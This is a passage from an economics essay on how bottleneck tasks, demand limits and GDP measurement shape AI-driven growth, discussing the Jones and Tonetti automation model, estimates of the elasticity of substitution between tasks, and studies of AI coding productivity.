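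This makes today's spending a poor guide to what will happen when AI cuts a price. Few people now pay for a private tutor, a lawyer to read their lease or software written just for them, perhaps mainly because of the cost. Demand for these services could grow rapidly for years as prices fall, as demand for cloth did after 1820. Demand for written articles and stock images is probably largely met already, as it was for cloth by 1980. If so, AI would add a good deal to growth while it made expensive services cheap, and much less afterwards.

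### What people buy next

When a product becomes cheap, households spend the money they no longer need for it on other things. Suppose AI makes products that account for 30 percent of spending almost free, and nobody wants more of them. Once the workers who used to make them have found other jobs, the economy can supply 43 percent more of everything else, which is growth of 2.4 percent a year if spread over 15 years. To quadruple the supply of everything else in the same time, AI would have to make products that account for three quarters of current spending almost free. Output of the remaining products would then grow 9.7 percent a year, but measured GDP would grow more slowly because people would use no more of the nearly free ones.

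The gain also happens only once. Growth continues only if AI then lowers the price of whatever people buy with the savings. American growth continued after farming was mechanized because much of the money and many of the workers moved to cars, household appliances and other factory goods whose production was also improving quickly. More recently the money has gone to health care and education. The economist Arnold Kling, whose column New Savanna reprints, points out that demand for both has grown faster than productivity for decades. He thinks AI has high potential in both fields, but he would bet that their productivity won't outgrow demand for at least two or three decades.

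Some of the savings may go to what Moll and Imas call relational goods, which people value because another person provides them. Live music and professional sport are examples. Jones also expects people to choose more such experiences as they grow richer.

In Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?*, Garicano argues that Europe already spends heavily on work of this sort. Tourism accounts for a tenth to a fifth of GDP in Spain, Italy and Greece, and by 2030 one in four people in the European Union will be over 65 and more likely to need care. But total spending on tourism and care overstates how much spending depends on customers wanting a person to do the work. A visitor to a family vineyard may really want to meet the family, but a patient with a broken hip mostly wants to walk again, and needs nurses because no machine can yet do their work. Better robots would remove the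 patient's need for nurses without changing what the visitor wants.

A modest taste for human service would also leave room for a lot of growth. Suppose people insist on human providers for services that make up 10 percent of spending, and everything else becomes free. If all workers then moved into those services, the economy could supply ten times as much human service. Reaching that limit over 30 years would mean growth of 8 percent a year. The economy would reach it sooner if people wanted more human service as they became richer, the way Victorians wanted more light.

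Such tastes may also weaken when a good substitute appears. Coey (2025) notes that Baumol's own example, the string quartet, no longer fits well. Players still need as long to perform a piece as they did two centuries ago, but most people now hear quartets as recordings, and Baumol accepted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. Telephone customers who had always spoken to an operator learned to dial their own calls. Coey expects the rewards for inventing substitutes to grow as human services become relatively more expensive. He concedes that technology cannot, by definition, satisfy people who want the authentic human version, and that the future economy depends on how common that wish turns out to be. Nobody knows how common it will be, because most services have never had a machine version good enough to choose.

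### New goods and what GDP counts

How much demand limits growth also depends on what GDP counts. According to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017), Nordhaus found that tracking the prices of candles, lamps and bulbs in the usual way would show light becoming three to five times more expensive between 1800 and 1992. The price per unit of light actually fell more than a hundredfold. Official figures therefore missed much of the improvement as it happened. AI services that improve from month to month could cause the same problem.

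GDP can also miss gains when a service becomes free. In Epoch AI's *Luis Garicano Not So Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Garicano imagines AI that gives everyone free medical and legal help. People are much better off, including villagers who never had a doctor nearby, but the money clients used to spend on those services drops out of GDP. In money terms, GDP recovers only when the spending and the workers have moved elsewhere, and former neurosurgeons may find that move very hard. Health gains could be the largest omission from GDP. The Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based medical research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more than any effect on growth.

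The economist Philip Trammell shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) that GDP can mislead even when statisticians record every price correctly. He imagines an economy that makes a single good and grows by 2 percent a year. AI then automates all production and makes a new good possible. For 14 years, productivity in making both goods grows by 30 percent a year. People already have about as much of the old good as they want, so they use the whole increase to make the new one and end up with 66 units of it for each unit of the old.

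After that, output of the old good doubles every year, while productivity in making the new good stops rising. The old good's share of all spending stays at one sixty-seventh because its price halves each time its output doubles. GDP therefore grows by 100 percent divided by 67, or about 1.5 percent a year. If nobody had invented the new good, GDP would be growing by 100 percent a year, but everyone would be worse off.

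In Trammell's example, machines do all the work, and growth slows because people have moved their spending to a new good that is no longer improving. In the usual account of the Baumol effect, growth slows because some existing activity resists automation. Trammell adds that if people's enjoyment of the old good has an upper limit, GDP growth can fall to zero no matter how fast output of that good rises. He suspects that enjoyment of real goods is limited in this way and that new goods have repeatedly raised the limit.

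Jess Riedel, replying to Trammell, argues that this is still basically the Baumol effect. He gets the same slowdown in a version with no automation and both goods available from the start, which suggests it comes from the assumed preferences. If so, there is little reason to think gains from AI will affect GDP differently from earlier gains. Riedel expects AI to bring rapid GDP growth as long as some people have ambitions without a natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

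Trammell thinks it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI will eventually push world growth above the roughly 10 percent a year that several East Asian economies sustained while catching up with richer countries. He does not see his example as a strong reason to expect slow growth. He argues that GDP is a weaker guide to technological power than people assume, because the historical link between the two may not hold when many new goods appear at once.

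Valuing everything at the prices of some past year would avoid the shrinking weights but create a worse distortion. At 1949 prices, today's transistor output would be worth vastly more than everything else in the economy combined. Trammell gives the example of someone inventing a cheap way to make caviar and a car that runs on it. GDP at last year's prices would rise enormously, although the world would look much the same.

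## How bottleneck tasks have limited US growth since 1950

Changes in spending can slow growth even when machines do every step of production. American farms, factories and offices have automated many tasks since 1950, but people still do the rest. Growth stayed near 2 percent a year over that period, though it might have sped up as the number of machines grew if each new one had made the economy more productive.

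The simplest model of automation fails this test. In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira described an economy that combines its tasks with a sigma of 1, so that plenty of one task can make up for a lack of another. Growth in output per worker equals the rate of general technical progress divided by 1 − f, where f is the automated share of tasks. If machines go from doing a third of tasks to two thirds, the model predicts that growth doubles from 2 percent a year to 4, but nothing like that happened in the United States.

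### Steady growth with almost every task automated

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, uses Zeira's model of automation but sets sigma, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1. Automating another task raises machines' share of income. Capital accumulation lowers it, because the goods machines make become cheaper and buyers don't buy enough more of them to offset the lower price. These effects balance if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. In an example that starts with no automation, machines' share of income rises from zero and levels off at about a third, while the fraction of tasks automated approaches 100 percent and output grows at a steady rate. Workers still earn about two thirds of income despite doing almost none of the tasks, because the tasks they do are the scarce ones.

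Growth in this model comes from workers concentrating on fewer tasks. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, each task left to workers gets 2 percent more labour. Automation also removes some bottlenecks. Together, the two effects make labour about 2.9 percent more effective each year if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (sigma) is 0.3, and 4 percent more effective if it is 0.5. Capital becomes less effective, because the same machines have to cover more tasks. Automation therefore raises output only if the economy has more capital per automated task than labour per human task.

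The constant fraction is an assumption. Aghion, Jones and Jones acknowledge that automation could be faster or slower than the balance requires, and that economists do not know enough to say which. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the pace of automation.

### Jones and Tonetti's model

The most recent full version of Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's paper, dated March 2026, starts from a formula much like the one behind the two-task example:

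output = Z × (sum over all tasks of weight × task output^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/sigma

task output = *m* × capital + *h* × labour

Here *m* is how much of the task one unit of capital can do, and *h* is how much one unit of labour can do. Both vary by task and over time. Z covers everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, sigma is below 1, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

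A firm gives a task to machines once machine productivity *m* divided by the cost of renting capital exceeds worker productivity *h* divided by the wage. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and handles 10 parcels an hour, which is $3 a parcel. A machine that rents for $50 an hour and handles 15 parcels an hour costs $3.33 a parcel, so the worker keeps the job. The firm switches if the machine improves to 17 parcels an hour, or if the wage rises to $34.

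Switching from a worker to a machine adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because the two cost the same when the firm changes over. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. If the machine's cost falls 4 percent a year relative to the worker's, after 20 years it does the task for less than half of what the worker would have cost. In the model, total factor productivity (TFP) therefore grows at the rate at which people and everything else improve, plus the machines' cost share times the gap between how fast machines and people improve.

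To use this equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how f had changed, which no statistical agency records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could do and that the industry needed both in 1950 and today, such as attaching tyres or installing windshields in car making. It then rated, for points about ten years apart, whether machines did each task fully, partly or not at all, and f is the average of those ratings.

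By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The pace slowed only a little after 2000, so the constant fraction that Aghion, Jones and Jones assumed is approximately right. Given the same rise in the share of tasks done by machines, Zeira's formula would predict that growth rose from 2 percent a year to 7.

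### What the accounting shows

From 1950 to 2023, the effectiveness of an hour of labour in private business grew by 2.3 percent a year, after an adjustment for labour's share of income. At a sigma of 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of human tasks a year contributed 2.4 percentage points of this growth. Changes in people's own skill at their tasks, together with everything in Z, contributed the remaining −0.1 points. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent. Together, these figures imply that machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. The gap was at least 3.2 points in every industry that Jones and Tonetti studied, and 9.5 points in computers.

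People hardly improved, but this excludes the effect of more schooling, which the official statistics already remove, and the effect of computers, which count as improvements in machines. Jones and Tonetti guess that today's college graduates are not much better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

The 3.6 points are a lower bound if the tasks that firms automate tend to use a lot of labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, are easy for machines, and vice versa. Firms would then automate first the tasks where workers are slow and expensive. This is plausible for calculation but less obviously so for digging or lifting.

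Next they consider what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines keep improving at the historical rate, but only on the third of tasks they already did. As those tasks become cheap, their share of costs shrinks, and further improvement matters less and less. Capital's share of income, which was 42 percent in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, or 87 percent. Actual TFP in 2023 was about 2.4 times its 1950 level. Without new automation, it would have been perhaps 12 percent higher than in 1950.

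The loss is smaller for single industries, partly because the data for most of them start in 1987, which leaves less time for the loss to build up. Computers lose only 20 percent of their growth, since much of their progress was general. Farming loses 28 percent, even though its data start in 1950. Farms already spend a large share of their budget on machines and other capital, so that share has further to fall.

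How much growth economists credit to automation depends on what they count. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. Almost none of it does if Apple counts as new only in its first year, and nearly all of it does if every company founded since 1900 counts as new. If only the moment of switching counts, automation contributed nothing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half. The 87 percent figure is for a different scenario, a 73-year ban on new automation.

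The tables show how the results change with sigma, and with an automation rate half as fast as ChatGPT's. The first table gives the minimum number of percentage points a year by which machines must have outpaced people.

| Assumption | All private business | Agriculture | Computers | Motor vehicles | Retail trade | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
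| Sigma 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Sigma 0.5 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Sigma 0.3, half the automation rate | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | −1.0 |

The second gives the share of TFP growth that would not have occurred if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 (for private business and agriculture) or 1987 (for the others).

| Assumption | All private business | Agriculture | Computers | Motor vehicles | Retail trade | Software |
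|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma 0.1 | 57% | 22% | 14% | 48% | 37% | 25% |
| Sigma 0.3 | 87% | 28% | 20% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| Sigma 0.5 | 134% | 39% | 30% | 74% | 73% | 95% |

A loss of 134 percent means productivity would have fallen without new automation. At a sigma of 0.5, the figures also imply that people's skills and everything in Z together got worse by at least 0.9 percent a year for seven decades. Jones and Tonetti mention ways this could happen, such as capital and workers increasingly ending up in the wrong firms, but a decline that large is hard to believe. The implied decline disappears only if sigma is about a quarter or less, or if ChatGPT overestimated how fast machines took over tasks.

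If ChatGPT's estimate was twice the true rate, machines' lead over people in private business could be as small as 0.1 points, and Jones and Tonetti give no figures for growth lost in that case. They label the numbers preliminary and plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Their January draft put the lead at 5 points or more, using a slightly different definition, and the March version puts it at 3. I trust the direction of these results far more than their size, because improving machines on a fixed set of tasks brings diminishing gains under any sigma below 1, while the 87 percent depends on a language model's judgement of how people made things in 1957.

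### What would infinitely good machines add?

The same framework gives a quick estimate of what AI could add by taking over one part of the economy. Divide all tasks into a group that AI will do infinitely well, with output *a*, and the rest, with output *b*. Then

output^r = *v* × *a*^r + *w* × *b*^r

where *v* and *w* are the weights of the two groups. With sigma below 1, r is negative, so *a*^r falls to zero as *a* becomes infinite, and the new output satisfies output^r = *w* × *b*^r. In competitive markets, the cost share of the second group before the change was *w* × (*b*/old output)^r. If the first group's cost share was s, this equals 1 − s. Dividing the new output by the old one gives

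gain = (1/(1 − s))^(sigma/(1 − sigma))

When s is small, the percentage gain is roughly s times sigma/(1 − sigma). At a sigma of 0.5 it is simply s.

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI did everything that software does now, at no cost and without limit, GDP would rise by about 0.9 percent at a sigma of 0.3, 2 percent at 0.5, and 6 percent at 0.75. Jones and Tonetti consider a larger case, all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is a third. At a sigma of 0.3 the gain is 1.5^(0.43), or 19 percent (they print 18). Jones also gives 19 percent for half of all inputs, but the match is a coincidence.

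These results assume that the freed workers stay idle, which is a strange assumption for a long-run estimate. In the two-task example with a sigma of 0.5, output doubles if they stay idle but quadruples if they move to the other task. In general, moving all the freed inputs multiplies the gain by another 1/(1 − s), raising the exponent in the formula from sigma/(1 − sigma) to 1/(1 − sigma).

The correction is more complicated for cognitive work, because freed office workers can double the labour on other tasks but not the number of buildings and machines. The next table is based on the assumptions that the economy has three equal parts (cognitive labour, other labour and capital) and that freed workers are as good at their new tasks as the people already doing them.

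| Sigma | Freed workers do nothing | Freed workers move | Workers move and capital doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 30% | 121% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 48% | 138% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 200% |

Spread over 15 years, the 19 percent gain adds 1.2 points to annual growth, the 48 percent gain adds 2.7, and the 138 percent gain adds about 6. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, and the country would have to build the extra capital, so the last column may describe the 2050s better than the 2030s. Still, the low figure that economists quote most often includes the least adjustment. Allowing for adjustment matters as much as choosing between a sigma of 0.3 and 0.5.

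If machines did 95 percent of today's work infinitely well and people always had to do the other 5 percent, output would rise 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (sigma) of 0.3. It would rise about 70-fold if all the resources used for the 95 percent could move to the other 5 percent. After that one-time gain, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at their remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest a few tasks that people may still do for decades, including calming a dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

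### Simulating the next fifty years

To estimate when the economy would reach each level, Jones and Tonetti assume it spends part of its output on research. Research improves machines quickly and people slowly, and it benefits from automation like any other activity. Machines take over each task when that is profitable. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds.

In Jones and Tonetti's first scenario, automation continues as it has across private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2.0 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with steady growth. They also consider three long-run outcomes, in which machines eventually do everything, never manage the last 3 percent of tasks, or come ever closer to full automation without reaching it. The three projections look the same for 75 years, partly because people's share of tasks shrinks slowly.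 If people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023 and lost 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks each year, they would still do about 10 percent in 2060.

In the second run, every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, and machines take over about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so this result means only that growth keeps accelerating until the model no longer makes sense. Because actual US growth was about 2 percent when this path began, the run represents a sudden switch to faster progress and does not fit the recent past.

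Jones's May 2026 slides update the March figures. Growth reaches 13 percent in the second run. In the first, it reaches 3.0 percent at the last date marked, slightly more than in March.

In the first run, the distant future is much less certain than the path to 2075 suggests. Jones and Tonetti calculate how strongly extra output feeds back into further growth, and growth explodes if this number exceeds 1. For private business they get 0.95, which leads to growth of 19 percent a year after a very long transition. By their rule of thumb, raising sigma from 0.3 to 0.5 at the same automation rate would raise the number to about 1.3, making growth explode. Lowering sigma to 0.2 would reduce it to about 0.9 and long-run growth to roughly 7 percent. Whether growth ever explodes therefore depends on sigma, even though sigma barely affects whether free software is worth 1 or 2 percent of GDP.

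### How good is the evidence on sigma?

Nobody has measured sigma between tasks for the whole economy, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity between capital and labour, which economists have estimated many times. When wages rise, firms put more capital into tasks that machines already do and hand over new tasks to machines. The usual estimates include both responses, while sigma covers only the first, so these estimates set an upper limit on sigma. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3 in their survey of published estimates, Alwyn Young gets 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval get 0.5 to 0.7. Sigma should therefore be below 0.3 if the survey is right, but could be 0.5 if Oberfield and Raval are right.

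*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a sigma of 0.5, which comes from Anders Humlum's estimate across three broad groups of occupations. It notes that other occupation-based estimates are above 1. Charles Jones, a leading growth economist, also co-wrote the Jones and Tonetti paper, and the two papers came out six months apart. Peter McCluskey's blog, Bayesian Investor, quotes a sigma of 0.2 from a later version of Jones and Tonetti's work. Economists therefore disagree about sigma among themselves as well as with AI forecasters, and the static gain from automating all cognitive work varies almost fivefold across the values in Jones's own papers.

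Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the fall since 2000 in the share of income that goes to computers, which fading demand for computing could also explain. The fall is also much smaller than a low sigma predicts. If the price of computing has fallen a hundredfold since 2000, which is probably an underestimate, then at a sigma of 0.3, with computers confined to the tasks they did in 2000, their share of income should have dropped about 25-fold. It dropped by less than a third. Either sigma is above 0.9, or companies kept finding new tasks for computers almost as fast as the old ones became cheap. I think the second explanation is right, and Jones and Tonetti's model allows for it, since machines in it keep taking over tasks. But in that case the chart alone reveals little about sigma, though it does show how much demand for computing can come from new uses.

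A single value of sigma may not apply in every case. The estimates come from modest changes in wages and machine prices, while the question about AI involves enormous ones. Sigma may also depend on how finely one divides the work. Korinek and colleagues treat contract review by AI and by a lawyer as different tasks, with the same sigma of 0.5 between them. If clients are happy with either, the true sigma for that pair is far higher. Between reviewing a contract and pouring concrete, it is probably close to zero.

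### Can research go after the bottlenecks?

The two-task example supports Coey's objection that firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. With a sigma of 0.5, once the first task is ten times more productive, doubling its productivity adds less than 5 percent to output, while doubling the second task's productivity adds 83 percent, so an inventor who could sell either improvement would work on the second.

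But inventors have always had that incentive. AT&T worked on its switchboards for decades because operators were its largest expense, and farm machinery makers focused on the harvest because it needed the most workers. Machines took over 1.7 percent of human tasks each year between 1950 and 2023, and that rate already includes whatever targeted research achieved. Coey's objection therefore changes the forecast only if AI makes targeted research more successful than it used to be, for instance because the same system can learn many different tasks. That is reasonable to expect, but the incentive alone doesn't establish it.

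*Data-Driven Automation* comes closest to modeling aimed progress. In it, machines improve at a task by collecting data as they do it. Data from one task can also help with related tasks, as recordings of one kind of customer call might help train a system for another. If such links connect all tasks, even indirectly, machines eventually do nearly everything, whatever the value of sigma. But with a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. People keep some tasks long after machines could do them, because the computing power costs more than the wage. Firms also collect too little data where it is scarce, since they ignore how much it will later help others. A government that wanted faster growth would direct more capital early on to the tasks with the least data.

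Coey makes two further suggestions. The first is to add digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment. In Jones and Tonetti's equations these would be another kind of capital, so adding them changes little unless they are good at tasks that other machines do badly. In that case, the real change is in how fast f rises. The second is that people and machines often do a task together. In the model, a computer never makes a worker better at the worker's own task. But a doctor who uses AI to reach a diagnosis is faster at something that remains a human task, and if this is common, bottleneck tasks can improve without full automation. I think this second point is more damaging to the simulations, because they assume that people improve by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti say they chose by introspection.

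### The fixed list of tasks

McCluskey objects that Jones assumes production needs a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti do so deliberately, because when every task is essential, adding a new one can lower output by creating one more thing that can go wrong. They therefore treat an invention as a new way to do an old task. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new products with new tasks, and report that it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

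The fixed list may bias the results in either direction. ChatGPT had to choose tasks that existed both in 1950 and today, so it left out newer work such as maintaining databases. People do much of this newer work, so leaving it out makes the automated share look too high. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that the economy creates new human tasks about as fast as it automates old ones, which would explain steady growth even if sigma is not below 1.

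Companies also get rid of tasks without automating them. Telephone companies had customers dial numbers themselves instead of building a machine to ask for them, and an online shop doesn't need a robot cashier. If firms can redesign a product so that a bottleneck task disappears, that task was always less essential than the formula assumes, and the long-run sigma is higher than the one economists measure from year to year. This seems to me a better argument against the slow forecasts than the missing new tasks, but redesigns also take time.

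### Is the past a guide to general-purpose AI?

McCluskey's main objection is to the data, which end between 2017 and 2023, before modern AI could have affected them much. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning began to transfer between tasks. Earlier machines each did one job, which is why automation left a long tail of human tasks. He expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade. He also expects AI to outperform people at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's examples growth depends on, including rewiring old buildings, by around 2030. Sigma would then matter much less to the forecast, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy rather than human labour. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

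He also says that the model, given his assumptions, should produce his forecast. This moves the argument from the theory of bottlenecks to the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti describe their two runs as extremes, and in the faster one machines take over about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The theory does not make 4 percent a maximum. Korinek and colleagues have a scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and at a sigma of 0.5 growth reaches 15 percent that year. They present it as one possibility and attach no probability to it. Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, summarizes a study by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis which finds that the price of AI models' output has fallen roughly a thousandfold. No machine in the historical data became cheaper nearly that fast.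 But bottlenecks limit the gains from cheaper output on tasks that AI already does, so the number of tasks AI takes over is a better guide to growth than the price.

I think McCluskey is closer to the truth on cognitive work than the slow run is. On physical work, his argument depends mostly on when he expects capable robots, and a robot that can do a job must also be cheap enough to build in large numbers. We can estimate how cheap from Jones and Tonetti's settings, which assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that capital wears out at 5 percent a year, and that $2.50 of capital now goes with $1 of annual output. If machines did all the work, investment alone would give growth of 30 percent a year only if each dollar of capital produced $1.75 of output a year. That is more than four times today's figure, which includes the help of human workers. A $100,000 robot would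 have to produce $175,000 of output a year after paying for the materials it used, or $70,000 if people invested half of their income instead of a fifth.

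## Software development, where AI has gone furthest

AI has taken over more of the work in software than in other fields, and software needs no robots or new buildings, so it gives the best evidence on whether the remaining tasks hold back output. The industry directly accounts for only about 2 percent of US GDP.

Software development involves deciding what to build, writing the code, reviewing it, testing it, releasing it and maintaining it for years. Writing code accounts for only 25 to 35 percent of the work, according to Dubach (2026). If AI doubled the speed of writing code and developers used the saved time to do more of every task, a team would produce 14 to 21 percent more. If writing code became instant, the team would produce 33 to 54 percent more. Larger gains require AI to speed up the other tasks too.

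### Half a million lines in eleven days

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own software, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded. In one project, Claude made more than 800 fixes, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

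The most striking projects are rewrites of existing programs. Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days by supervising copies of Claude. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that much of the work used a model Anthropic had not yet released. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, up to 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and every batch of changes went through two reviews meant to find faults. The result did not compile into a working program, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

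The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June. It starts 10 percent faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

Before AI, companies rarely attempted such projects. In 2021 the software company Sentry needed about ten engineers and 18 months to convert 95,000 lines from JavaScript to the related language TypeScript. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* estimates the cost at $2 million to $4 million, or $20 to $40 a line. Bun's AI bill was 31 cents a line, not counting Sumner's pay.

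Rewrites suit AI unusually well because the old program defines what to build, and anyone can test the new program against it. But users gain little from a rewrite, at least at first, because the new program does what the old one did.

### What trials and company records show

The best-known trial found that AI made developers slower. In early 2025 the research organization METR studied 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

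That result describes tools that are nearly two years old. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by 18 percent for developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for new recruits, but both intervals included zero. The sample had also become skewed. Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, 30 to 50 percent held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks METR assigned to the no-AI group. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 12 percent on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten a lot, compared with 6 percent overall.

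Field experiments that gave AI to randomly chosen developers in their normal jobs have had mixed results. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes three experiments with 4,867 developers, in which an early tool that suggested code as people typed increased completed tasks by 26 percent. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) note in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that other experiments found no significant change in output.

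For newer tools, the best company data come from Microsoft, which in early 2026 gave its engineers Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that write and run code on instruction. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers who started using either tool in the first full week of January with engineers who never did. Over 115 days, the users merged 24 percent more pull requests (batches of changes accepted after review) than the non-users' record predicted. The gain showed no clear sign of fading, though it was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April.

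Engineers who chose to start early may differ from the rest, but the same method showed no effect when Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran it as if the rollout had happened the previous October. The 24 percent is a gain over older AI tools, which Microsoft's engineers had used for years. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools. A merged pull request can contain anything from a corrected typo to a new product.

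*Agentic Much?* (2026), an earlier study of open-source projects, reports that projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor produced more in the first two months, while their code grew more complex and automatic checkers flagged more possible faults. This is a reason to track quality as well as quantity.

### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the fullest attempt to follow code all the way to users. It tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and compared each new AI user with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The agents in the third column work alongside the developer, and the last column adds agents that work alone and return finished changes.

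| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of 23 percent in commits. That is too small to explain the gains from agents. The results for releases are less solid, since releases rose by 29 percent among Claude Code users but barely changed among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. The data mostly predate the models of 2026, and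 Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply when a stronger model, Opus 4.5, came out in late 2025.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort, such as assembling or reviewing it. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A, this stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75 × A^r + 0.25)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/sigma

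The autocomplete data fit best with a sigma of 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. With these values, applying the formula five times to the 3.3-fold rise in lines of code gives a 9 percent increase in releases, close to the observed 10 percent. Even unlimited code would increase releases by only 9.5 percent in total, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster.

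Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, about twice that ceiling. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with the later stages. Developers may also have moved the time they saved into those stages, which the formula doesn't account for.

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code gives another way to estimate the gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, assumes that Anthropic's staff used to spend half their time coding and that AI sped up nothing else. Their total output should then have risen about 2.8-fold. The estimate stays between 2.6 and 3.1 for any sigma from 0.3 to 3. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people move to the other work once code takes less time to write, so only an enormous speedup could have produced so much code.

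AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that the same increase at Anthropic, together with smaller speedups on difficult code, would reduce the gain to about twofold. When Anthropic polled its researchers in March 2026, they guessed fourfold, which the company thinks was somewhat too high.

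Kwa also argues that sigma must be at least 0.5, because at 0.3 an eightfold rise in code would require a 114-fold speedup in coding. Correcting for wordy code weakens this argument, because the rise is then 4.4-fold and a sigma of 0.3 requires a speedup of only about 20-fold, with staff spending 11 percent of their time on code. That is plausible for a company whose AI writes most of its code, so Anthropic's figures are compatible with the low sigma that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

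### When tasks multiply one another

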